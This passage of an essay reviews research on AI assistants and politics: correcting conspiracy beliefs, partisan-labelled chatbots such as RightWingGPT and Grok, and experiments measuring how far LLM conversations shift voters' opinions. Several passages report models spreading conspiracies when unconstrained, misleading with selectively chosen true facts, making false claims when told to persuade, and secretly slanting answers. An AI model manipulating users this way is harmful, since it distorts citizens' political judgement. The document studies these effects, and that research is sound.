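These false beliefs had all circulated for years, so researchers and journalists had had time to collect evidence against them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried the method within days of the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about seven points compared with an unrelated chat, with no reliable difference between the parties. After the Trump shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts and more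 often pointed out how much was still unknown. Admitting uncertainty can apparently persuade people too, though the later effects on similar beliefs were mixed.

### Experts who are wrong or share a politics

Expert agreement can be mistaken. In early 2020, American health officials told the public not to wear masks against COVID-19, and in April they reversed the advice. An assistant that repeated the first advice would have spread it to everyone who asked. Defenders of this view can reply that the voter's other sources were no more reliable, and that the assistant could have given the date and strength of the evidence. The officials also wanted to save masks for hospitals, so their advice reflected that aim as well as their judgement of the evidence. An assistant should report the evidence and the aim separately.

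Political leaning is harder to deal with, because it can affect a whole profession at once. If most economists would like a claim to be true, their endorsement should count for less, just as a newspaper's does when it backs its usual party. Agreement is more convincing when it comes from people with different politics, and the organizers of the economists' panel in Koehler's experiment chose members of varied political affiliation.

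Lupia's model implies that a reader who suspects the experts' motives has little reason to care how many of them agree. An assistant therefore has good reason to show her the evidence as well as the level of agreement, and the dialogues suggest that evidence can persuade people who distrust its source.

But false evidence persuades people too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of and had a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argue for or against it. Arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. When the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. Some of the remaining increase came from true statements the AI had selected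 to suggest a false conclusion. Checking each sentence for accuracy is therefore not enough, because an assistant can also mislead people through the weight it gives to each fact.

### Where facts end

Critics also doubt that an assistant can separate facts from values as neatly as the minimum-wage example suggests. The economists on the panel had to judge whether a higher minimum wage would make it "noticeably harder" to find work. Two of them could expect the same 1% fall in jobs and give different answers, because one thinks 1% is noticeable and the other doesn't. Claims that a vaccine is "safe" or that election fraud is "widespread" have the same problem.

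The philosopher Richard Rudner made a deeper objection in 1953. He argued that scientists must decide how much evidence to require before they accept a claim, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A regulator might act on a 5% chance that a chemical causes cancer but want much stronger evidence before approving a drug. Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. An assistant can often do the same by replacing "noticeable" with a number and "safe" with a rate of side effects. This reduces the problem, but the assistant still has to choose which effects to mention.

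### Losing one side's trust

Even an accurate assistant may have to correct one party's supporters more often than the other's. After the Trump and Kirk shootings, for example, Republicans started out believing the conspiracy theories more strongly than Democrats did. If Republicans see the assistant as partisan, it will persuade them less, and some may stop using it.

The experiments give some grounds for optimism. *Just the Facts* combines three of them and finds that the dialogues worked better on people who trusted AI more, but still lowered belief by about 11 points among those with fairly low trust. In the GPT-4o experiment without safeguards, being argued out of a theory slightly raised people's trust in AI, by 0.37 on a seven-point scale. But these participants had initially been unsure of the theory. The researchers also paid people to finish one conversation, which is weak evidence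 of whether someone would return to an assistant that had corrected her ten times.

Outside those experiments, people's trust already depends partly on their existing beliefs. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, found that people who accept the scientific consensus on climate change consider ChatGPT's answers more credible. PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* describes a chatbot that appealed to conspiracy believers by offering both mainstream and alternative news. An assistant might win over sceptical users the same way, but it would risk the false balance that the third view is meant to avoid.

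Defenders can answer that softening the facts to keep an audience removes the reason for trusting the assistant. They can ask the assistant to apply the same standard of evidence to errors popular in each party and to explain what would change the conclusion. It can also acknowledge that accepting a fact doesn't commit anyone to a policy. A conservative who accepts that people are warming the planet can still oppose a carbon tax because it would raise fuel prices.

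### When the evidence is mixed

On a question like the minimum wage, the assistant can report that economists are divided. Presenting both sides does little harm in such cases, since the comments in Koehler's study hardly changed how much agreement people saw on the divided questions. Deciding where division ends and consensus begins is harder. Few people would call a question open when 93% of experts agree, but at 70% either label would be reasonable. The assistant could avoid choosing a threshold by always giving the percentages, but surveys of experts cover only a small share of political questions.

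Probably nobody has surveyed economists about Measure K. The assistant would have to estimate expert opinion from studies of other cities, with different caps and housing shortages, and Dana could not easily check the estimate. It might conclude that the cap would probably reduce building, but that nobody can predict with much confidence by how much. If she is weighing new homes against the security of current tenants, she needs to know how many fewer homes would be built, and the evidence may not be enough to estimate that.

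## Fourth view: many assistants with declared leanings

Dana can't easily check an assistant's estimate of how a rent cap would affect construction, so she depends heavily on how the assistant weighs the evidence. On the fourth view, she should at least know which way it leans. People who hold this view think no assistant can be fully neutral, because someone has to choose its training material, its sources and its words. They would rather have a choice of openly conservative, socialist and libertarian assistants than a single one whose maker denies that it leans. They argue that an open leaning is more honest than a hidden one, and that citizens could compare assistants as they compare newspapers.

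Variety also answers the argument from scale. In the earlier example, 50,000 voters asked one assistant about Measure K, and its verdict moved 2,000 votes the same way. If half of them had used an assistant that favours rent caps and the other half had used one that opposes them, about 1,000 votes would have moved each way. But this works only if the rival assistants have audiences of similar size. If 80% of the voters used the same assistant, the margin would still shift by 2,400 votes.

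### What a known leaning is worth

An invented example shows why the label matters. Suppose a free-market assistant advises against a rent cap 90% of the time when the cap would be bad for the city, and 60% of the time when it would be good. Dana thinks a proposed cap is equally likely to be good or bad, and the assistant tells her to vote no. If she knows those two rates, she should now think the cap is 60% likely to be bad. If she wrongly believes that the assistant gives the right advice 90% of the time, whether a cap is good or bad, she will think it is 90% likely to be bad.

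She can do better by also asking an assistant with the opposite leaning, which supports caps 90% of the time when they are good and 60% of the time when they are bad. If both tell her to vote no, the odds that the cap is bad are six to one, or about 86%. So two openly biased advisers who agree are nearly as useful as one unbiased adviser who is right 90% of the time. But they will disagree slightly more than half the time, which leaves her at even odds. The calculation also assumes that their mistakes are independent.

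### Partisan models and their makers

David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, has done the most to build models based on this view. Rozado (2024) gave political tests to 24 chat models, most of which came out left of centre. In 2023 he had further trained one of OpenAI's models on conservative writing, for less than 300 dollars, and called it RightWingGPT. He and Steve McIntosh, who runs a think tank on political polarization, then added LeftWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT, which is designed to integrate the two sides. Their combined system shows users all three answers at once. The case for it in The Fulcrum is that bias always exists, so a system should offer several perspectives instead of denying that it has one. Rozado told Fox News that people who see all three "can expand beyond their own views and make up their own minds".

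Rozado also compared the wording of these models with speeches in Congress. He found that LeftWingGPT sounded like a Democrat, as he intended, and that every mainstream chatbot he tested also sounded more like Democrats than Republicans. For people who hold the fourth view, the main difference is that users can tell LeftWingGPT's leaning from its name.

Elon Musk's company xAI is the best-known challenger to the mainstream assistants, but it doesn't declare a leaning. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces xAI's standing instructions for Grok 4, an earlier version of its assistant. They allowed Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". But Musk has intervened when he disliked an answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that in July 2025, Grok named misinformation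 and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the response idiotic, and the next day he released a version that named low birth rates.

So xAI and its rivals provide some of the variety that the fourth view calls for, but without the label. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, describes an October test that pressed models to name a candidate in 479 American races. When the models picked a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time and OpenAI's model chose the Democrat 97% of the time. The companies' ordinary chat apps declined to answer the same question.

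### Rival products, a setting, or an advocate on request

People could get declared leanings in three ways. Rival companies could each sell an assistant with its own politics, and Dana would choose a side once, when she signed up. One company could offer a political setting, which she could change from one question to the next. Or an ordinary assistant could argue for any side on request. She might ask it for the best case against Measure K and then for a tenant organizer's reply. OpenAI's 2025 rules already allow its assistant to make such arguments.

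Writers on pluralistic alignment, a field that aims to make AI reflect the range of human values, have mostly focused on what a single system can do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes models that present the whole range of reasonable answers, as Rozado's combined system tries to, from models that a user can steer towards one outlook, as with a political setting. In *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, published by Tech and Social Cohesion, the peacebuilding adviser Lena Slachmuijlder proposes "multi-partiality", an idea from conflict mediation that means engaging all sides fairly without treating them as morally equivalent.

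A setting would also give users control over a slight shift towards their own politics that already happens without their asking. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same election questions with its memory of earlier conversations on and off. In the preliminary figures, the answers with memory on moved towards the user's own party by a tiny amount, 0.10 standard deviations.

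An advocate on request is the version least likely to leave people hearing only views they already hold. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes questioning a chatbot about immigration while it played a typical member of the other party. A comparison group debated whether cats or dogs are better. The paper reports that the contact reduced hostility between the parties. But the researchers had assigned people to the conversation. An ordinary user has to think of asking for the other side. If she doesn't, she gets the assistant's default answer, so someone still has to decide how that answer should treat contested questions.

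### What readers of the partisan press gained and lost

American newspapers once declared their political leanings openly. In *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (2006), the economists Matthew Gentzkow, Edward Glaeser and Claudia Goldin report that 11% of urban daily papers were politically independent in 1870, rising to 62% by 1920.

Readers of a party paper knew whom it supported and could discount its endorsements, as Knight and Chiang found that modern readers do, but they still lost information. Gentzkow and his co-authors compared coverage of two corruption scandals, Crédit Mobilier in the early 1870s and Teapot Dome in the 1920s, and found much less bias and charged language in coverage of the later one. Readers couldn't supply the facts a party paper left out unless they bought a rival paper too, which took money and time. Asking a second assistant takes almost no money or time, so a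 defender of the fourth view can argue that readers would lose less information today.

The economists attribute the change to growing scale and competition, as cheaper newsprint and better presses let papers reach far more people. A publisher who wants to sell to a whole city has reason not to offend half of it. Leading AI models cost a lot to develop but little to offer to one more user, so their makers have a similar reason to appeal to supporters of both parties. Competition may therefore produce several assistants that all claim to be neutral, rather than assistants with declared leanings.

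### Do people choose assistants by politics?

Party makes little difference to whether Americans use chatbots at all. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use them. Democrats use AI somewhat more at work, but *The Politics of AI* shows that this gap is not statistically significant after accounting for education.

Most people don't seem to pick a brand for its politics either. In February 2026, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 8% Grok and 6% Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). Republicans and people who lean Republican make up about 45% of adults, so even if every Grok user were in that group, fewer than one in five of the group would use it. Among recent users of AI tools in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026),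 40% relied mainly on ChatGPT, 39% on Gemini, 4% on Claude and 2% on Grok. Many people also know too little about the companies to choose between them politically. In tracking polls reported in Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report* (2026), 80% of Americans had no opinion on whether to trust xAI, and 73% had none on Anthropic.

Republicans and Democrats do regard the companies differently, but not in the way the products' leanings would suggest. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024, while Anthropic's gap was one point. The Harris Poll, which ran the survey, had only about 325 ratings per company, so the party figures are rough. Laughlin's larger polls also found more trust among Republicans. Across ten AI brands, the share of Republicans who trusted a brand exceeded the share who distrusted it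 by an average of 18.8 points, compared with 10.9 for Democrats. Yet *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people in both parties thought AI models' answers leaned left. Republicans apparently judge OpenAI more by its place in the economy, or by the Trump administration's support for AI, than by what ChatGPT writes about politics.

Sorting is much clearer where people choose a fact-checker in public. On the social network X, users can tag Grok or Perplexity under a post to ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied 1.67 million such requests and found that those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. People may tag Grok partly to show other users where they stand, which matters less in a private conversation.

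People also sort themselves by politics when someone offers them a choice of political leanings. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) let 293 Americans choose between two fact-checking chatbots. Both ran on the same OpenAI model, but one drew on outlets such as the *Guardian* and *Mother Jones* and the other on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

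Brookings warns that building conservative alternatives will deepen polarization, and this result gives that worry some support. Defenders can reply that people already choose their newspapers and channels this way, and that more than a third of the conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot. An assistant with a political setting could also show the other side's answer beside the one the user chose, as Rozado's system does.

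### What a label does for the reader

He and colleagues also tested whether people can protect themselves once they know a chatbot's leaning. They assigned another 412 people to use both chatbots in turn and showed them the typical sources of each. Trust in a chatbot rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale when it called a true headline true, and fell by 0.96 when it called a true headline false. Later experiments on persuasion similarly found that noticing a bias didn't remove its effect.

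Users' trust in a true headline rose a little less when it favoured the other party and came from a chatbot they saw as politically distant. Such caution is sensible when a source supports its own side, but here the source was right. The X study found something similar in a survey experiment. People's responses to a fact-check depended on their party when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Some of this caution is probably unnecessary, since *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a test in which Grok's verdicts matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, about as often as the professionals matched one another.

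A label can also be wrong. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, offers a chatbot called Truth Search that cites mostly conservative outlets. When Brookings gave it two political quizzes, its answers placed it on the left in both, probably because it runs on Perplexity's technology. A conservative who trusted the brand would have been less skeptical of its answers, while a liberal would have corrected for a conservative leaning that wasn't there.

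Even an accurate label may be too simple to be useful. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes and that is presented as less biased. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if its author were more conservative than Wikipedia's, but for Democrats this was true only about half the time. The more conservative the politician, the more conservative the author seemed, and this pattern was about twice as steep in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. A reader who knew that Grokipedia "leans right" and corrected every article by the same amount would misjudge many of the articles about Democrats. On local questions, a party label may not help her at all, as with California's 1988 insurance initiatives.

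But a declared leaning lets an assistant surprise people. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked to chatbots that spoke openly as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Polarization fell when a chatbot defied the expectations attached to its party. An unlabelled assistant can't have this effect because people have no party label on which to base their expectations.

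### Many leanings, few builders

Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, which seems to rule out a range of assistants as varied as the press. Defenders can answer that a leaning can be added cheaply to someone else's model. Rozado spent a few hundred dollars doing so. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned to reflect specific political ideologies* (2024) describes a similar method, in which researchers further trained existing models on Truth Social posts to make them lean right and on Reddit political discussions to make them lean left. He et al. needed only instructions and a list of permitted sources.

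However, cheap partisan assistants can be worse products. When Brookings tested Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, it gave consistently conservative answers, but it changed its response to 42.5% of the questions when the researchers repeated them, and it often jumbled its words. In He and colleagues' experiments, the right-leaning chatbot recognized 80 to 86% of true headlines and the left-leaning one 88 to 91%, although both used the same model. People who choose an assistant for its politics may therefore give up some accuracy without knowing it.

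Shared models also weaken the case for comparing assistants. If a conservative and a socialist assistant run on the same underlying model, both may inherit its mistakes about how rent caps affect building. When they agree that Dana should vote no, the chance that they are right could be well below 86%, and she couldn't tell this from their labels.

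## Do assistants change political opinions, and is it the argument or the source?

Each of the four views assumes that what an assistant tells Dana can affect how she votes on Measure K. Experiments show that a conversation with an AI can change political opinions, sometimes by a lot. But most of these experiments tested models instructed to persuade people, and Dana would usually be talking to a model without such instructions. It is also unclear whether people respond to the AI's arguments or to the AI as a source. An assistant is a cue-giver, like a party or a newspaper, only if people respond to it as a source.

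### Models told to persuade

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. Almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the researchers told each model which side to argue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion 9.4 points further towards the model's side than in a control group. Among people who initially disagreed with that side, the difference was 15.2 points.

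The researchers also gave the models different instructions to compare ways of arguing. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the models personal information about participants added less than half a point, although many people worry that an AI will exploit what it knows about each user. Across the conditions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

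How a company trained a model mattered more than the model's size. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of equal size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the later one differently. Hackenburg and his colleagues estimate that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. They also built a system that drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of GPT-4o, so building a persuasive chatbot doesn't require a large company.

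Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the later GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, so about nine or ten were false. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to invent facts made more false claims without persuading people more. The models may have made them because they had to produce so much evidence at once.

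Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI can also change people's preferences between candidates. Their *Nature* paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, reports experiments on the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. More than 2,000 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale before and after a short conversation with an AI model. A model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

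The ballot measure divided the parties less and produced larger effects, as the research on older cues would predict. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the AI argued for legalization.

Here too, models that relied on facts got some wrong, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". Two campaigns that used the same model honestly could therefore mislead voters to different degrees.

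*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models changed political opinions more than real campaign videos did. It tested seven models in experiments on 19,145 Americans. On whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, a conversation with a model raised the share in favour by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a campaign video of up to a minute raised it by 13.5. The models raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video from an earlier study. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI was also more persuasive than human experts.

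The finding about facts did not hold for every model in the comparison. Telling the models to use facts made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Chen, Kalla and Le analysed 4,790 conversations and found that those with more sources and numbers did not produce larger shifts in opinion. Shifts were larger where the model suggested an action, such as calling a legislator, and smaller where it argued with the participant. These are only correlations, and a model might well suggest calling a legislator because the participant has already been persuaded.

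Conversation may not be essential to persuasion. Hackenburg and his colleagues found conversation 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, but Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Instructing a model to persuade can also fail, as it did with GPT-4o in the British experiment by Luettgau and colleagues.

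### Models that only answer

A model can influence people without being told to. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) asked 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six widely used models on its ordinary settings. Most discussed a policy topic such as taxes, voting rules or how chatbots should behave, and a control group discussed travel. Among those who discussed American politics, 44% reported that the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points, in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that movement is noise, because people seldom give exactly the same answer twice. The effects were modest compared with those of models told to persuade.

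Hewitt and his co-authors then compared the changes with those in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction after a chat as after deliberation. This suggests that some of the influence came from learning about the policies. Unlike deliberation, however, the chats did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

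The models in that study had no assigned side. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) secretly told GPT-3.5 to answer as a liberal, as a conservative or neutrally. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans use it to learn about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion. Opinions still shifted towards the model's side, even among people from the opposite party. For example, Democrats who talked to the conservative model came to support conservative causes more than Democrats who talked to the neutral one did.

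In a second task, the same people divided a city's spare money among four services, then discussed their choices with the model and revised them. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, when the model's politics opposed the participant's.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
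| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Participants who noticed the bias were not significantly less affected by it. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because Fisher and her colleagues could not randomly assign who noticed, and with 299 people they could easily have missed a moderate protective effect. Even their neutral model moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on the topics that liberals usually support.

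A short text can have a similar, though much smaller, effect. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), 1,912 Americans read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, either from Wikipedia or written by GPT-4o in response to a neutral request. They then answered questions about strikes and about social justice in school curricula. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 and GPT-4o readers averaged 3.57. The AI summaries contained no factual errors, so the difference must have come from wording, emphasis or the choice of facts.

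That is a difference of a tenth of a point, and Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, called the effects modest. He deliberately chose little-known events and expected that summaries of the September 11 attacks would not have changed anyone's views. The comparison can't show which text was slanted. GPT-4o made readers more liberal than Wikipedia did, but what that implies about GPT-4o depends on whether Wikipedia itself leans left or right.

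AI assistants sway people more easily on policies that are little known. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, biased information from an AI strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The information had less effect on people who had already encountered this way of voting.

### Does it matter that the speaker is an AI?

Researchers can separate the source from the argument by keeping the words the same and changing who people think wrote them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and her colleagues had Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. Some saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, others saw one naming a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale,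 and the label made no difference. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*, the 1,601 participants read about subjects such as importing medicines and paying college athletes, on which party positions are not prominent.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found the same in conversation. Their chatbot, an earlier version of Claude, argued for giving immigrants the lower tuition. It told some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.00 on a five-point scale.

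Both labels in the first experiment named an expert, and neither gave the reader any reason to suspect a motive. Under Lupia's model, they should then be equally persuasive, so the experiments don't show that people attend only to the argument. They suggest only that being an AI is neither an advantage nor a handicap in itself, and they leave open what happens when people think the AI is ignorant or hostile.

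People give conflicting answers when asked how much they trust an AI, and their answers predict their behaviour poorly. In experiments by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or got no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. By contrast, the 2,011 Americans in the experiment reported in *Can AI-attributed news challenge partisan news selection* trusted AI-written news as little as news from the other side's outlets, and were equally unwilling to read it. People may want an AI's help with their own decisions but not want it to replace journalists.

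Some evidence suggests that an AI can influence people without giving an argument. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports that people followed ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma about as readily without reasons as with them. The same was true when the researchers presented the advice as coming from a human moral adviser. But someone facing a painful choice may welcome any recommendation that lets them stop deliberating, so the result may not carry over to opinions on a policy such as a rent cap.

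Even a fact-filled argument can persuade partly through its source. A participant who hears 25 claims in one conversation can't check them, and may reasonably take so many specific facts as a sign that the AI knows the subject, much as she would take a doctor's title. If so, she accepts the conclusion without having followed every step. The study of ranked-choice voting fits this explanation, since people who tend to think of machines as accurate and objective were more susceptible to biased content.

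### Looking neutral as a source of influence

If people give weight to what an assistant says because they think it takes no side, it should influence them less when they learn that it favors one. Two experiments bear on this.

In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, some saw a label from GroundNews (which classifies news by political leaning), and others saw neither. Both raised average belief in the headlines. But GroundNews influenced readers mainly when the headline suited their own politics, while ChatGPT influenced them about equally for headlines on either side. People believed a headline more when ChatGPT called it accurate and less when it called it inaccurate. The number of likes and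 shares made no reliable difference.

ChatGPT seems to have worked here as an unusually bipartisan cue. However, its labels described accuracy, while GroundNews labels describe politics, so people had good reason to treat them differently. The headlines ChatGPT called inaccurate may also have been less plausible to begin with, which would exaggerate the gap between its favourable and unfavourable verdicts.

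DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for instance about rent control, trade deficits or tax cuts. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to talk each person out of the belief. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from material skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version also described the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

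On a scale from 0 to 4, belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, after the strongest warning. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The milder warning, without Altman, was nearly as effective. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly, and the effect did not depend on whether the mistaken belief was popular in the participant's own party.

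The AI had the same instructions and the same case to make in every group, so the 28% drop is the part of its persuasive effect that came from people trusting it to be neutral. The drop was probably larger among participants who took the warning seriously, because the average includes some who read it and still thought ChatGPT was neutral. Most of the effect remained, though, because people can consider a speaker's reasons without trusting the speaker, and many participants evidently found the AI's reasons good.

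DiGiuseppe and Robison read the transcripts to find out how the warning worked. People who got the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, which suggests they had not stopped paying attention. This may also explain why the result differs from that of Fisher and her colleagues, who found that noticing a bias did not protect participants. A person warned before the conversation has a reason to look for counterarguments from the first reply, while one who notices a slant on her own may already have accepted much of what the model told her.

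An assistant that people believe to be impartial will therefore change their opinions more than an openly partisan one making the same arguments, whether or not the belief is correct. A company with a hidden preference or an unintended slant would thus gain influence from a reputation for fairness. Declaring a leaning, as the fourth view recommends, gives up some of this influence, which defenders of that view would count as an advantage.

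Warnings also have a downside. In this experiment, the AI argued for views that economists broadly accept, and the warning left people more attached to their mistakes and less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. A politician who calls ChatGPT biased can make its accurate answers less persuasive, along with its slanted ones. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports that even a warning that names no party can reduce an AI's influence. Either kind of warning helps only if the AI would have misled people.

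### How long the effects last, and how many people they reach

Persuasion can affect an election only if some of it lasts until people vote. Hackenburg and his colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third remained after more than a month. Chen and his colleagues found that about 57% remained after five weeks, when the effect had fallen from 0.363 to 0.206 on a five-point scale. A three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy had almost the same effects at both times. The survey experiments on party cues followed people for only a few days, so nobody knows yet whether an AI's arguments outlast a party's endorsement.

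Researchers paid all these participants to talk to an AI. Those in the election experiments were also told that the AI would try to persuade them, which a typical user wouldn't know. In a 2025 study, Chen and his colleagues therefore divided persuasion into two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter persuaded by a chatbot, compared with $100 using traditional methods. But they judged traditional campaigning much easier to expand, because it is hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to a campaign's chatbot.

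People use general-purpose assistants of their own accord, but such an assistant normally isn't instructed to persuade them. So the largest effects in the experiments came from a kind of chatbot that few voters will seek out, and the chatbots that voters do use have shown smaller effects.

A rough calculation shows what a small effect could do. Suppose that 13% of voters consult an assistant about an election, as in Britain in 2024, and that its slant changes the votes of 2% of them, all in the same direction. The favoured side's share of the vote then rises by

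0.13 × 0.02 = 0.0026, or 0.26 percentage points.

Among a million voters, 2,600 would switch, changing the margin by 5,200 votes. That would decide only a very close contest. The share of voters who switch is about an eighth of the share that Reeves and colleagues associated with the *Sun*'s endorsements. The 13% comes from a survey, but the 2% is an assumption, because the experiments on ordinary assistants measured opinions rather than votes. The calculation also assumes that users are as likely to vote as everyone else and don't pass the advice on to friends. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

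| Change to the example | Shift in vote share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.26 |
| Half of the users have an assistant with an equal and opposite slant | 0 |
| A fifth of the users have an assistant with an equal and opposite slant | 0.16 |
| Only a third of the effect lasts until election day | 0.09 |
| The assistant changes the votes of 10% of its users | 1.30 |

The last row might apply to a technical ballot measure that no party has taken up. That effect would be large for a source most voters never consult.

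Rival assistants cancel out each other's effects only if they slant in opposite directions. If five assistants all lean the same way by the same amount, the shift is still 0.26 points. Hewitt and his co-authors give some reason to take this possibility seriously. They tested six models from six companies, including xAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, and found strikingly similar effects on opinion. But similar effects don't necessarily come from a shared slant. If every assistant correctly tells voters that a measure would cost twice what its backers promise, votes will move together because people have learned something true. We can't tell from the size of a shift whether slant or accurate information caused it.

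### An experiment still to be done

None of these studies shows whether people respond to an assistant's political position, stated without reasons, as they respond to a party's. Experiments on party cues vary who supports a policy but don't include AI. Gallegos and her colleagues compared an AI with a human expert, but every message contained an argument and no source was a party. The study of moral advice removed the reasons but wasn't about politics. No published experiment seems to present the same political position without reasons and vary only whether it comes from an AI, a party or an expert.

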